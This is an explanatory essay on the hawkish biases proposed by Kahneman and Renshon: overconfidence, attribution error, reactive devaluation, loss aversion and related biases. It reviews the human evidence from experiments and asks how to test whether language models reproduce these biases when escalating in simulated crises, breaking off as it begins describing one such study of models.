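# Human hawkish biases and the escalation choices of language models

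## Seven human biases that favour hawks, and what copying them would mean

A hawkish bias is a systematic error that makes a decision maker more suspicious, hostile or unwilling to concede than an impartial observer would be. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics, and Jonathan Renshon, then a doctoral student in government at Harvard, proposed the idea in a short article in the magazine *Foreign Policy* in 2007. They were writing about national leaders, but the idea is also relevant to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from text written by people and may pick up human errors along with human knowledge.

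Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries in simulated crises, and models have escalated, meaning they raised the level of threat or force in the conflict. The imitation hypothesis is that models escalate because they reproduce hawkish biases in human text. This could be true of only some biases, so researchers need to distinguish them before looking for them in models.

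### What Kahneman and Renshon claimed

*Hawkish Biases* (Kahneman and Renshon, 2009) expanded the magazine article into a book chapter. While listing the errors of judgment that psychologists had documented over the previous few decades, Kahneman and Renshon noticed that nearly all of them made people in a conflict more hawkish. By "hawkish" they mean "a propensity for suspicion, hostility and aggression in the conduct of conflict", along with less cooperation and trust when the parties turn to settling it. They kept that definition in their 2017 revision of the chapter.

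They claim that when a leader hears conflicting advice from a hawk and a dove, the biases will usually make the hawk's case more persuasive than it deserves to be. The hawk can still lose the argument, and the hawk can be right. But over many decisions, on this account, the biases lead to more hostile choices than leaders would otherwise have made.

Judging that something gets "more than it deserves" requires a standard, and politics rarely has one. A bias exists when errors fall more often on one side of the truth than on the other. For example, drivers overrate their skill far more often than they underrate it. Where nobody knows the truth, Kahneman and Renshon treat the opinion of a knowledgeable but uninvolved observer, or the later verdict of history, as the unbiased judgment. They admit that hindsight makes it too easy to find flaws in decisions that ended badly, and that nobody can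 prove a bias was at fault in any single decision.

Research on machines faces the same difficulty. To show that a model's recommendation of a blockade is biased, researchers have to say what an impartial observer would have recommended, and for an invented crisis there may be no good answer. Some of the seven biases can be tested without that judgement. If two options differ only in their wording, or two peace plans only in the name of the author, a decision maker who treats them differently has made an error whichever choice was right.

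Kahneman and Renshon claim that the biases favour hawks on balance, not in every case. Doves have the same minds as hawks and can be overoptimistic about talks, and Kahneman and Renshon concede that optimism has no clear direction in a tense situation that could still go either way. They also concede that in the 1930s too many European politicians excused Hitler's conduct as a reaction to Germany's position after the Treaty of Versailles, when a darker view of his character would have served them better. They report "no deep reason" for the overall pattern and say only that it is intriguing. Without a reason, we can't rule out that the list leans towards hawks partly because of which errors psychologists happened to study.

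The underlying evidence came from laboratories rather than conflicts. People in the experiments valued mugs and chose between gambles. For this reason Kahneman and Renshon offer the biases as "templates" for recognising patterns in complicated events, and compare them to the training of a histologist, who learns from many slides what a type of cancer cell looks like. They say that templates are much weaker than explanations or predictions. Some readers took the argument to be stronger. The Opinio Juris blog post *Why Hawks (Almost Always) Win* (2007) summarised it as saying that biases, rather than politics or strategy, may predispose leaders towards force. Renshon himself said in an interview for Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War* that biases are not the main explanation for decisions to go to war, and that beliefs, ideology and material constraints all matter a great deal.

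### Misjudging oneself and the adversary

The first bias is positive illusions, or overconfidence. People overrate their own abilities, believe they control outcomes that they do not, and expect better fortune than their peers. In one experiment that Kahneman and Renshon describe, people used a button to try to make a particular colour appear on a screen. They came away believing that they had substantial control, although a computer had determined the colours. This overconfidence seems to arise partly because people focus on their own skills and plans and forget that their competitors have them too. New owners of small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80% or more, but only about a third of small businesses succeed.

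In a war, the neglected competitor is the enemy. Except in the rare cases where one side fights for honour knowing it will lose, wars generally start when each side thinks it will probably win. If one government puts its chances of winning at 70% and its rival puts its own at 60%, the estimates add up to 130%, so at least one is too high. Experiments with wargamers and negotiators also suggest that people overestimate their chances. In one study, though, Japanese participants were much less prone to unrealistic optimism than Canadians, which complicates comparing machines with a single human level.

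The fundamental attribution error is a bias in how people judge the other side. They explain what others do too much by character and too little by situation, because they see the act but not the pressures behind it, and the act itself suggests a matching character. In the classic demonstration, *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) gave 51 psychology students at Duke University a short essay about Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's answer in a political science exam. Some readers saw an exam question that let the writer pick a side, while others saw one that told the writer which side to take. All estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (extremely against Castro) to 70 (extremely in favour).

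| | Pro-Castro essay | Anti-Castro essay | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer picked the side | 59.62 | 17.38 | 42.24 |
| Exam question set the side | 44.10 | 22.87 | 21.23 |

The gap in the second row was 21 points. It would be about zero if an assigned essay carried no information about its writer. Kahneman and Renshon write that judgments in the two conditions differed only slightly, which overstates the result, because the gap fell by half. Jones and Harris concluded that people do take account of the situation, but perhaps less than a rational analysis would require. The averages also don't show how much readers disagreed. Among the ten students who read an assigned pro-Castro essay, the variance was more than eight times that of any other group. Jones and Harris inferred that some of these students had discounted the essay almost entirely, while others gave it more weight than its context.

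Whether those who leaned on the essay were reasoning badly is less clear than it looks. Jennings (2010), in *Determining the Internal Consistency of Attitude Attributions*, worked out what a reader ought to conclude from the reader's own assumptions. Put attitudes on a line from against (negative) to in favour (positive). A writer with attitude *a*, under pressure of strength *s* to argue position *p*, produces on average an essay at

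a(1 − s) + ps

where *s* runs from 0 (no pressure) to 1 (irresistible pressure). Take medium pressure, s = 0.5, to argue the favourable position p = 2. An opponent at −2 will then write a neutral essay, at 0, while a supporter at 2 will write one at 2. A reader who thinks that people behave like this, and who sees a wholehearted essay at 2, should lean towards "supporter" even with full knowledge of the assignment. By adding the assumption that very few Americans of the time favoured Castro, Jennings reproduced the pattern in the table. The readers' judgments may therefore have been consistent with their beliefs. They were probably still wrong, because in other studies, where participants really wrote essays to order, readers' guesses sat closer to the essay than to the attitudes that the writers reported. On this reading people go wrong about how strongly a situation can push someone, and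 their inference from there is sound.

As with the essay, a neighbour's troops on the border may reflect circumstances or disposition. The neighbour may have sent them because of an election at home, or in response to one's own exercises, in which case reassurance could work. If the troops reflect a settled hostility, friendly gestures are probably futile. The attribution error favours the hostile explanation. When someone they distrust behaves well, people tend to do the opposite and credit circumstances ("they had to do that"), so the hawk's view of the adversary survives both a refusal to yield and a concession. More thought does not obviously help. In a computer game, players who had spent several minutes imagining the others' motives and strategies were more suspicious of their partners, and this kind of rumination also made people surer of their mistaken judgments.

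Reactive devaluation means rating a proposal lower because an adversary made it. Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge that leaders have a duty to be wary of offers from untrustworthy sources, so only wariness beyond what an unbiased observer would think appropriate counts as bias. Experiments can isolate this bias by changing only the stated author of a peace plan.

People know their own intentions so well that they overestimate how visible those intentions are to others, an error called the illusion of transparency. Players in a truth-telling game overestimated how easily others could spot their lies, and negotiators overestimated how well the other side understood what they wanted. A government with peaceful intentions that makes this error will see little need to reassure anyone. Its adversary sees a threat, responds in kind, and then looks like the aggressor. Kahneman and Renshon cite the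 American drive to the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, during the Korean War. Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, wrote in his memoirs as though the Chinese could have had no reason to feel threatened by the advancing forces. China had warned that it would intervene if any but South Korean forces crossed the 38th parallel, and it did, with almost 800,000 troops.

### Losses, gambles and false certainty

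The next three biases come from prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk that Kahneman developed with the psychologist Amos Tversky. Unlike standard economic theory, it holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their current situation, rather than by their total wealth, and that they do not weight outcomes strictly by probability. Because the reference point depends partly on how a problem is described, the theory allows for framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same options are described as gains or as losses.

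Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave both parts a formula. The value of an outcome *x* is

v(x) = x^α for gains

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses

and the weight that a person gives to a loss of probability *p* is

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

To estimate the parameters, they had 25 graduate students choose repeatedly between gambles and a series of sure amounts. The median values were 0.88 for α and β, 2.25 for λ and 0.69 for δ. The weighting curve for gains has the same form, with a slightly lower parameter of 0.61. Because the exponents α and β are below 1, each further dollar matters a little less than the one before. The parameter λ measures loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size; a value of 1 would mean equal weight. Loss aversion shows most directly in gambles that mix gains with losses. The students would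 accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the other outcome was a win of about $202.

Loss aversion also appears without any gambling. In a classroom experiment that Kahneman and Renshon recount, half of the participants were given a coffee mug to keep and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. The others were offered a choice between a mug and money, and named the sum that was worth as much to them as the mug. Both groups would go home with either a mug or cash, but the owners, who saw the mug as something to lose, valued it at $7.12, while the others valued it at $3.50.

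Negotiators experience their own concessions as losses and the other side's as gains, so an equal exchange feels unequal to both. Renshon gave Harvard Magazine the example of a treaty in which each side scraps 100 missiles. He said it takes a $25 gain to make up for a $10 loss, and the 1992 formula gives nearly the same ratio, since 2.25^(1/0.88) is about 2.5. As an illustration, if that ratio applied to missiles, each side would want the other to scrap about 250 in return for its own 100, and no treaty could satisfy both.

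Governments do sign arms treaties, so the effect must have limits. The mug effect does not apply to goods that people hold to trade, and experienced dealers in sports memorabilia show little of it. This suggests that missiles a government built as bargaining chips should be easier to give up than missiles it regards as part of its security. Later researchers have also disputed how general loss aversion is.

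Territorial disputes can be worse, because people absorb gains at once (the mug was "theirs" within a minute) but adjust slowly to losses. After one country seizes a province from another, the new owner soon regards the province as its own while the old owner still does, so both see themselves as having something to lose.

This matters because of what people do when they face a loss. Risk seeking in losses means preferring a gamble to a certain loss of equal expected value, the expected value being the average result over many repetitions. Here is the standard problem:

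- a sure loss of $900, or
- a 90% chance of losing $1,000 and a 10% chance of losing nothing.

The gamble also costs $900 on average. A large majority of people take it. With the 1992 parameters, the two options are worth

sure loss: −λ × 900^0.88

gamble: −λ × w(0.9) × 1,000^0.88

Dividing both values by λ × 1,000^0.88 makes a certain loss of $1,000 count as 1. The sure loss then has a weight of 0.9^0.88, or about 0.91, and the gamble has a weight of w(0.9), or about 0.77. The gamble is the smaller loss, so the formula matches the majority's choice.

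The loss-aversion parameter drops out because both options contain only losses, so it multiplies both. A person with λ = 1, who feels gains and losses equally, would choose the gamble, and so would a person with λ = 5. The choice is therefore not evidence of loss aversion, in a person or a machine, though it is easily mistaken for it. The choice comes mostly from how people weight probabilities. With the curved value function and correct probability weights, the comparison is 0.91 against 0.90, close to a tie. With a straight value function and the distorted weights, it is 0.90 against 0.77. Kahneman and Tversky called this distortion the certainty effect, because people overweight certain outcomes relative to probable ones. They illustrated it with Russian roulette, where most people would pay more to remove the last bullet than to reduce the number from four to three.

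Taking the gamble once is not a mistake under rational choice theory, which requires consistency but no particular attitude to risk. In the version of the problem that Harvard Magazine printed, the sure loss is $890, so the gambler gives up $10 on average for a chance of losing nothing. The case for calling the choice a bias rests more on how people choose between gains. A large majority prefer a sure $850 to a 90% chance of $1,000, and so give up $50 on average for certainty. Most people therefore switch from taking the gamble to refusing it when the outcomes are gains instead of losses, although the odds are the same in both problems.

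The tendency to gamble when facing losses holds only when the losses are probable. Tversky and Kahneman found that 87% of their subjects' choices were risk seeking when the probability of loss was one half or more. When it was 10% or less, 80% were risk averse. The median student found a 5% chance of losing $100 as bad as a sure loss of $8, which is more than the average loss of $5. That is why people buy insurance. An experiment that uses improbable losses should therefore find risk aversion.

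A side that is losing a war can settle now and accept certain defeat, or fight on with a slim chance of avoiding it and a large chance of something worse. The bias favours fighting on. Renshon saw it in the American debate over Iraq, where withdrawal meant certain defeat and sending more troops left open the possibility of some sort of victory. Leaders also have a non-psychological reason to persevere, because giving up now may harm them personally as much as losing later. A historian studying one long war will find it hard to tell the bias from this self-interest.

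Pseudo-certainty is the certainty effect applied to an outcome that only looks certain. It arises in decisions with several stages. In one game, players have a 75% chance of getting nothing and a 25% chance of going on to a second stage. Before the game starts, they have to choose what they would receive in the second stage, either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, and 74% of people chose the $30. When people chose directly between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, 58% chose the $45. The two problems are the same, since 80% of 25% is 20%. In the two-stage version, people seem to ignore the first stage and reason as if they had already reached the second, where the $30 is guaranteed.

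For the conflict version, Kahneman and Renshon turn to Israel's debate over the Sinai Peninsula, which it captured from Egypt in 1967. Israeli hawks argued that the territory would be invaluable in the next war. That was true, in the second stage. The first stage was whether there would be a next war, and giving the land back might make one less likely. The danger that mattered was

P(war) × P(defeat, if war comes)

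and the hawks' argument attended only to the second term. Some invented numbers show how this can mislead. Say that with the Sinai in Israeli hands there is a 40% chance of war and a 10% chance of losing it, an overall risk of 4%. Say that without it the chance of losing a war triples to 30%, but the chance of war falls to 5%. The overall risk is then 1.5%. Someone who assumes the war sees 10% against 30% and keeps the land. Israel agreed to give up the Sinai in the Camp David Accords of 1978, and Kahneman and Renshon take the decades of peace that followed as strong evidence that the hawks were wrong, though a single case cannot show how likely war would have been otherwise.

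### What a language model could take over from people

Developers make a language model in two stages. They first train a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, on an enormous quantity of text from websites, books and other sources. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the one that came next. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it does not reliably answer questions or carry out requests. In the second stage, called post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, on ratings that people or other models give to its answers, and on tasks that a program can check, until it follows instructions and behaves acceptably.

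Hawkish biases could enter in the first stage by two routes. First, the training text contains products of biased judgment, such as speeches, memoirs, editorials and arguments about wars. A network has to capture something of how cornered leaders talk to predict how a cornered leader's speech continues. Second, the text contains psychological writing about the biases themselves. The mugs, the Castro essays and the gamble over $900 are standard examples, and discussions of them usually report what most people chose and why it was odd. A model can draw on either kind of material to answer the $900 problem.

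The simplest possibility is that the model copies the human pattern at human strength. If 80 of 100 people take the gamble over a sure loss of $900, the model should take it about as often, and should switch to the sure loss where people do. According to the 1992 formula, the typical person stops gambling once the sure loss falls below about $750, and prefers a sure loss of $50 to a 5% chance of losing $1,000. A model that made the same switches would be strong evidence of copying, while a match on the original problem alone would be weak evidence.

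A model could also exaggerate the human pattern. It might take the gamble 100 times out of 100, or choose as if λ were 5. Gambling every time would not necessarily show a stronger bias. If 80% of the relevant human text favours the gamble, a system that always gives the likeliest answer will gamble every time. People vary more than this: among the 25 students Tversky and Kahneman tested, the share of risk-seeking choices for probable losses ran from 58% to 100%. A hundred runs of one model are more like one person answering a hundred times than like a hundred people answering once, so a comparison should look at the spread of the answers as well as the average.

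Post-training might weaken the bias or reverse it. A developer who rewards careful calculation could end up with a model that calculates that both options cost $900 on average and shows no preference. One who rewards caution could go too far and get a model that concedes where an impartial observer would stand firm, which is a dovish error. Researchers can credit post-training with either result only if they also test the base model and find the human bias there, because a chatbot that shows no bias may never have had it.

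The remaining possibility is a machine-specific tendency, a regularity in a model's choices that has no counterpart in people given the same task. For example, a model might favour the first option on a list when people given the same list do not. Without a human comparison group, researchers cannot distinguish such a tendency from a human habit that psychologists have not yet measured. The answer may also differ among the seven biases. One model could copy people's devaluation of an adversary's offer, show less overconfidence than they do, and respond to ultimatums in a way that people do not.

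Even a perfect match with human choices would leave the cause open. In the $900 problem, prospect theory gives two reasons for taking the gamble, curved values and distorted probabilities, while loss aversion, the cause many people would name first, contributes nothing. Similarly, a reader of the Castro essays who reasons badly can give the same estimate as one who reasons well from a false belief about social pressure. Language models add further possible causes. A model may gamble because it learned the distorted weights, or because it reproduces what most people chose in a famous experiment. It may escalate in a simulated crisis because it misjudges the adversary, or it may misjudge nothing and continue the story in the usual way, since histories and novels give more space to crises that led to war than to those that didn't.

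Changing the task can help tell these causes apart. Recall of a textbook answer should fail once an experimenter changes the numbers and replaces the dollars with, say, fishing rights, while a learned distortion of probabilities should carry over. A model that is following the plot of a crisis should escalate less when it is given the same decision as a dry table of options and odds. The table should make little difference to a model with a settled suspicion of adversaries, as long as an adversary is still named.

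## Tests on people in conflicts: wargamers, negotiators, groups and leaders

Kahneman and Renshon drew mostly on experiments in which the participants had no adversary. A few researchers have looked for the same biases in people who had a real or imagined adversary: players in a war game, Israelis reading peace plans, and activists explaining the other side's actions. This work is less tidy than the work on gambles, but closer to what language models do in a simulated crisis.

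### Confidence and the decision to attack

Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues tested the link between overconfidence and war in *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006). As Kahneman and Renshon describe it, the players came from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, and were not all students. Each led a fictional country for six rounds. In every round, players divided their country's wealth among the military, infrastructure and cash, and could negotiate, surrender, fight, threaten or do nothing. They were paid to take part and could expect a bonus if they won, which they could do with any of several strategies.

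Before the game, the players ranked themselves against the others. The average rank in a group of 20 has to be 10.5, so if the players place themselves seventh on average, they are overconfident as a group, whoever goes on to win. The players were generally overconfident, and those who attacked without provocation were especially likely to be. The effect was statistically significant only for men.

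The bonus makes this hard to apply to real leaders, since people may attack in a game just to win. Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) raised this problem themselves in *Dead Certain* and ran a second experiment without an opponent or a prize. They asked 130 men at the University of California at Santa Barbara, mostly students, to respond as US president to three crises, each described in a few hundred words. In each crisis, the men could conciliate, negotiate or attack. In the Latin American case, the president could let a socialist leader nationalise American interests and only cut diplomatic ties, negotiate compensation for the companies, or have special forces and the CIA help a local officer stage a coup. The instructions stressed that there was no right answer, and the attacks carried serious risks.

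| Crisis | Conciliate | Negotiate | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked airliner | 11.5% | 46.9% | 41.5% |
| Taliban resurgence in Afghanistan | 10.0% | 46.9% | 43.1% |
| Possible coup in Latin America | 9.3% | 73.6% | 17.1% |

Negotiation was the most common choice in all three crises, but the share of attacks was more than twice as high in one crisis as in another, so there is no single human rate of escalation to compare models with.

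The men also rated, from 0 to 10, how likely their chosen policy was to succeed. Those who chose more aggressive policies were more confident in them. The rank correlation was a modest 0.19 (p = 0.006), where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two orderings match perfectly. In the hijacking alone, the relationship was too weak to distinguish from chance. Conservatism predicted aggression better, with a correlation of 0.31, but confidence was still related to aggression after controlling for ideology. General optimism about life was unrelated to aggression, so a questionnaire about a person's or a model's general outlook would be a poor substitute for asking how likely they think a particular plan is to succeed.

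Johnson and colleagues point out that confidence is not the same as overconfidence. Nobody can say whether these invented policies would have worked. The correlation could also arise without bias. Suppose that success earns 100 points, attacking loses 50 and negotiating loses 10. An attack is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 50%, while a negotiation needs only a chance above 10%. Unbiased presidents who followed this rule would be more confident when they attacked.

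Johnson and colleagues considered this explanation and rejected it, partly because Republicans were more confident than Democrats even when both had picked the same policy in the same crisis. This held in all but one of the comparisons, but the samples were small and none of the differences was statistically significant. The innocent explanation still seems possible, and it will also be possible in tests of a language model unless the experimenter fixes the true odds.

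Kahneman and Renshon cite experiments by Margaret Neale and Max Bazerman in which negotiators who overestimated their chances of success conceded less than realistic negotiators and reached deadlock more often.

### Peace plans and the enemy's motives

Reactive devaluation has better evidence from a real conflict than most of the other biases. In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) showed people real peace plans and varied who they said had written them. Israeli Jews thought less of a plan from their own government when they believed the Palestinians had written it. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side.

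The effect also appeared within one side. When the experimenters attributed a proposal to Israel's dovish government, Jewish hawks saw it as relatively bad for their own people and good for the adversary, but Jewish doves did not. Arab participants thought the same proposal was bad for Arabs and good for Jews. The size of the human bias therefore depends on the reader and how they feel about the supposed author. A language model has no nationality, so an experimenter has to assign it one or test whether it favours a side without one.

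Even when the terms of a plan stay the same, the name on it can carry information, so rating the plan lower when an enemy's name is attached is not necessarily an error. According to *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010), people who can't tell what a proposal is worth may reasonably treat an enemy's support for it as a warning. If a plan promises "appropriate security arrangements", it matters who decides what is appropriate. In their third study, Maoz and colleagues examined how far people interpret the terms themselves differently when the named author changes. To the extent that they do, some of the lower rating is ordinary inference, and the participants went wrong mainly because the experimenters had misled them about the author. A stricter test would use terms that leave little to interpret, such as a fixed number of troops leaving by a fixed date.

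The evidence for the attribution error among people in a conflict comes from interviews that Daniel Heradstveit, a Norwegian political scientist, conducted with political activists in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria for a book published in 1981. Kahneman and Renshon report that the activists attributed too much of their adversaries' hostile behaviour to character and disregarded the context, and that the pattern reversed when the adversary did something positive.

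Researchers can establish this pattern through interviews, but they can't easily show that it is a mistake, because they have no independent measure of how hostile the adversary was. Someone who already believes that a neighbour is hostile is also being consistent when he attributes a friendly gesture to outside pressure, just as Jennings argued that readers of the Castro essays could be consistent with their own assumptions. But a person who reasons this way will find it very hard to discover that the original belief was wrong. Even students who had learned about the error kept giving the situation too little weight.

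### Groups and officials

Leaders usually have advisers, and a group might catch its members' errors. Joshua Kertzer, Marcus Holmes and colleagues tested this in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (*International Organization*, 2022). They ran three large experiments on three biases: reactive devaluation, risk seeking in losses, and the intentionality bias, the tendency to assume that harmful acts are deliberate. The intentionality bias is closely related to the attribution error.

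Groups were just as biased as individuals. It made no significant difference whether a group had a hierarchy or its members decided as equals. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. The groups were temporary, unlike cabinets with years of shared experience, and the experiments did not test the other biases on the list. Still, the results count against the idea that hawkish biases appear only when people answer questionnaires alone.

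Groups may even worsen a related error called escalation of commitment, which means putting more resources into a failing project because of what has already been spent on it. Kahneman and Renshon cite research suggesting that this tendency is stronger when a group considers the decision and when the person who made the original decision is still in charge. Both conditions are common in government during a long war.

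Students and members of the public may also be poor stand-ins for professionals. Experience helps with some biases but not all. The sports memorabilia dealers who showed little attachment to what they owned had presumably learned from thousands of trades. But in an experiment that Kahneman and Renshon describe, professional financial analysts making forecasts in their own field were just as overconfident as students. National leaders get far less practice at starting wars than dealers get at trading, so experience probably doesn't reduce their biases much.

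Direct tests of politicians have given similar results. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), by Lior Sheffer, Peter Loewen and colleagues, compared serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with people outside politics on a set of decision problems. The politicians were more inclined to continue with a failing course they had sunk money into, and more attached to whichever policy the researchers presented as the status quo. The way a problem was framed also strongly influenced their attitude to risk. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer pooled 162 treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. Few of these tasks involved a decision to use force, so they can't settle how a president would behave in a crisis, but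 they do shift the burden of proof onto anyone who says that leaders are immune to these biases.

Officials also differ a great deal from one another, which an average over them would hide. Johnson and colleagues recount Lloyd Etheredge's 1978 study of senior US State Department officials. Those who behaved more dominantly towards subordinates and family members were more likely to endorse the threat or use of force in 49 American foreign policy crises between 1898 and 1968. Etheredge could predict an official's preferences from this trait alone with more than 75% accuracy.

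### Do the biases really favour hawks?

Kahneman and Renshon made a stronger claim in their original magazine article than in their later chapter. In 2007 they wrote, "All the biases in our list favor hawks", a line the economist Robin Hanson quotes in his blog post *Do Biases Favor Hawks?* By 2009 they had weakened this to "almost without exception". In the meantime, the journalist Matthew Continetti had objected that many biases also favour doves. Another economist, Bryan Caplan, complained in *Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases* that even in the chapter, the pair never went through the biases one by one to ask whether each could also produce a dovish error, and whether it does.

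The exercise is worth doing, and several of the biases turn out to depend on the circumstances.

Loss aversion is the clearest example. In negotiations, it makes concessions painful and so favours hawks. But a country at peace and content with what it has also has something to lose by starting a war. If it weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, it should refuse a war that offers even odds of winning or losing a province of the same value. Kahneman and Renshon link loss aversion to the status quo bias, the tendency to keep things as they are. They cite Harvard employees who kept their old health plan when different and possibly better options appeared, while new employees offered the same options chose differently. When the status quo is peace, this bias favours doves. Their best answer is the example of the seized province, where the two sides disagree about what the status quo is.

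Risk seeking in losses also applies only to the losing side. The winning side is choosing between gains, where people tend to prefer a sure thing, so it should be unusually willing to settle. Whether the war continues then depends on whether the winner offers enough to persuade a loser who is inclined to gamble. Because one side can keep a war going by refusing to stop, the loser's hawkish tendency has more influence than the winner's dovish one.

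The attribution error reverses when people like someone: they attribute that person's good behaviour to character and make excuses for the bad. A government that trusts the wrong neighbour will therefore miss a threat, as the politicians who made excuses for Hitler did. The claim that the error favours hawks holds only where distrust already exists. Distrust is present in most international crises, so the claim applies to most crises but not to foreign policy as a whole.

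The illusion of transparency can also lead to dovish errors, which may be just as dangerous as hawkish ones. A government that thinks its resolve is obvious may not issue a warning, and an adversary who would have heeded one then attacks. Because doing too little can result in war, it is better to score a decision maker's actions and beliefs separately from the outcome of the crisis, especially in simulations where the outcome depends on what other players do.

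Another objection is that suspicion is often right. Kahneman and Renshon reply that only excessive suspicion counts as bias. This is sound but harder to apply than it looks, because caution can be sensible even when a threat is unlikely. If trusting a hostile neighbour does ten times as much harm as arming against a peaceful one, arming is the better choice whenever the chance of hostility is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. A leader who arms when the evidence supports a 15% chance looks overly suspicious to an outsider but has made no error. Believing the chance was 60% on the same evidence would be an error. Researchers can detect it only if they ask people for their probability estimates as well as their decisions.

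Hanson objects that overconfidence may be useful. In his view, confidence is a credible signal of ability, and people who displayed it gained more than they lost through their mistakes. If so, overconfidence could serve a nation's selfish interests even while it makes the world more violent. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) gives this some formal support with a computer simulation of competing agents in which overconfidence in war brought adaptive advantages. But Johnson and colleagues suspect that overconfidence helped our ancestors because a fighter's bluster could frighten the man in front of him, and that modern war, with mass armies and leaders far from the battlefield, has removed this advantage. A commenter on Hanson's post argued more simply that a bias is a failure to see the truth, even when it is beneficial. That seems right by definition. It also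 means that finding a hawkish bias does not by itself show that a country would be better off without it.

Finally, the list may be unrepresentative. Nobody seems to have checked whether the pattern Kahneman and Renshon noticed holds in a list of biases compiled for another purpose. Caplan thinks they left out points that would have helped their case. One is social desirability bias, the pull towards saying what sounds good. "Let's stand up for our country" sounds better than "maybe we'll lose", which should help hawks in any public debate. Another is Philip Tetlock's finding that political experts are bad forecasters. Caplan argues that killing innocent people is wrong unless the benefits are fairly certain, so if nobody can reliably predict that a war will do good, leaders who trust the experts will fight too many wars.

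Some biases that favor restraint are also missing. People tend to judge a harmful action more harshly than a failure to act that does equal harm. Psychologists call this omission bias, and it ought to restrain a leader considering a first strike. Because biases could be added on both sides, counting them can't establish much. Examining one bias and one type of decision at a time is more informative.

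### How strong are the human biases?

To claim that a model exaggerates a human bias, a researcher needs to know how strong the bias is in humans. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) brings together the three most relevant estimates for loss aversion, which disagree badly. All three are estimates of the loss-aversion parameter λ from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies.

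The last column gives the largest loss that a person with that λ would risk on a coin toss to win $6. It is $6 divided by λ, which ignores any curvature in how people value money.

| Meta-analysis | Mean λ | Largest acceptable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, 150 studies | 1.96 | $3.06 |
| Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, 17 studies | 1.31 | $4.58 |
| Yechiam and Zeif, part of Brown's data | 1.07 | $5.61 |

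Brown and colleagues' 2024 estimate is close to the 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman found in their 25 students. A year later, Yechiam and Zeif reanalysed the same data using only lotteries in which the gains and losses were of equal size and did not appear in order. Loss aversion almost disappeared and was not statistically significant. Yechiam is also an author of the paper that summarises the dispute, so that summary does not come from a neutral party.

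His restriction has a reasonable motive, however. If an experiment offers gains of up to $40 and losses of up to $20, someone with no strong feelings who simply accepts the better half of the bets will accept those where the gain is at least twice the loss, and will appear to have a λ of 2. If gains and losses both ran up to $20, the same habit would give a λ of 1. Listing the bets in order from best to worst causes a similar problem, because it encourages people to switch from accepting to rejecting near the middle. But excluding most existing designs may also exclude real loss aversion, and gains and losses outside experiments are not always equal in size. Until someone resolves this, it is safest to say that the average person's λ is between 1 and 2 and depends on the bets offered.

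This is a serious problem for comparing models with people. A model that accepts a coin toss to win $6 as long as the possible loss is no more than $4.50 has a λ of about 1.33. That makes it much less loss averse than people by the first estimate in the table, typical by the second, and more loss averse by the third.

Only one form of the attribution error, the actor–observer asymmetry, has a similar difficulty. Textbooks often say that people explain their own behaviour by the situation and other people's by character. Bertram Malle pooled 173 studies of this asymmetry in *The Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Attribution* (2006) and found average effects between −0.016 and 0.095 standard deviations, which is practically zero. A model without the asymmetry would therefore be behaving much as people do.

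Behind that average, though, Malle found that the asymmetry held for negative events and reversed for positive ones. People blame their own bad behaviour on circumstances and other people's on character, and do the opposite with good behaviour. This is close to what Heradstveit heard from his activists, and the asymmetry for negative events is the part that would make a government misread a hostile act. Malle's result doesn't contradict the Castro experiment, since Jones and Harris asked only how people judge someone else. A fair test of a model would present hostile and friendly acts separately, because averaging over them could hide a real bias, and would vary whether the model's own country or the adversary had committed them.

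The benchmark for risk seeking in losses is firmer. Most people gamble when a loss is likely, whatever their λ, and groups in the study by Kertzer and colleagues showed the bias as strongly as individuals did. The direction of reactive devaluation is well established, but the size of the effect depends on the reader's politics. Overconfidence varies with sex, culture and perhaps whether there is a prize for winning. In all these cases, a published average is a poor substitute for testing people on the same questions as the model, with the same numbers and on the same side of the conflict.

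## Experiments on how models choose when facing losses

Risk seeking in losses is one of the easier human biases to look for in a model, because most people show it and an experimenter can state the odds exactly. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Kenneth Payne (2025) tested for it by putting five models in charge of a company, a career, a sports team and a country in a dispute with its neighbour. He concluded that models have absorbed the bias from human language and that its strength depends on what the decision is about, but his data support a weaker conclusion.

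### The same odds in sport, business and war

The five models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with and without "thinking" (written reasoning before the answer). o3 always reasons this way. Payne left out Google's stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro because it often refused to make the military decisions.

Each scenario had a gain version and a loss version. Both offered three options:

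- 0.5 points for certain,
- a 50% chance of 1 point, otherwise nothing, or
- a 25% chance of 2 points, otherwise nothing.

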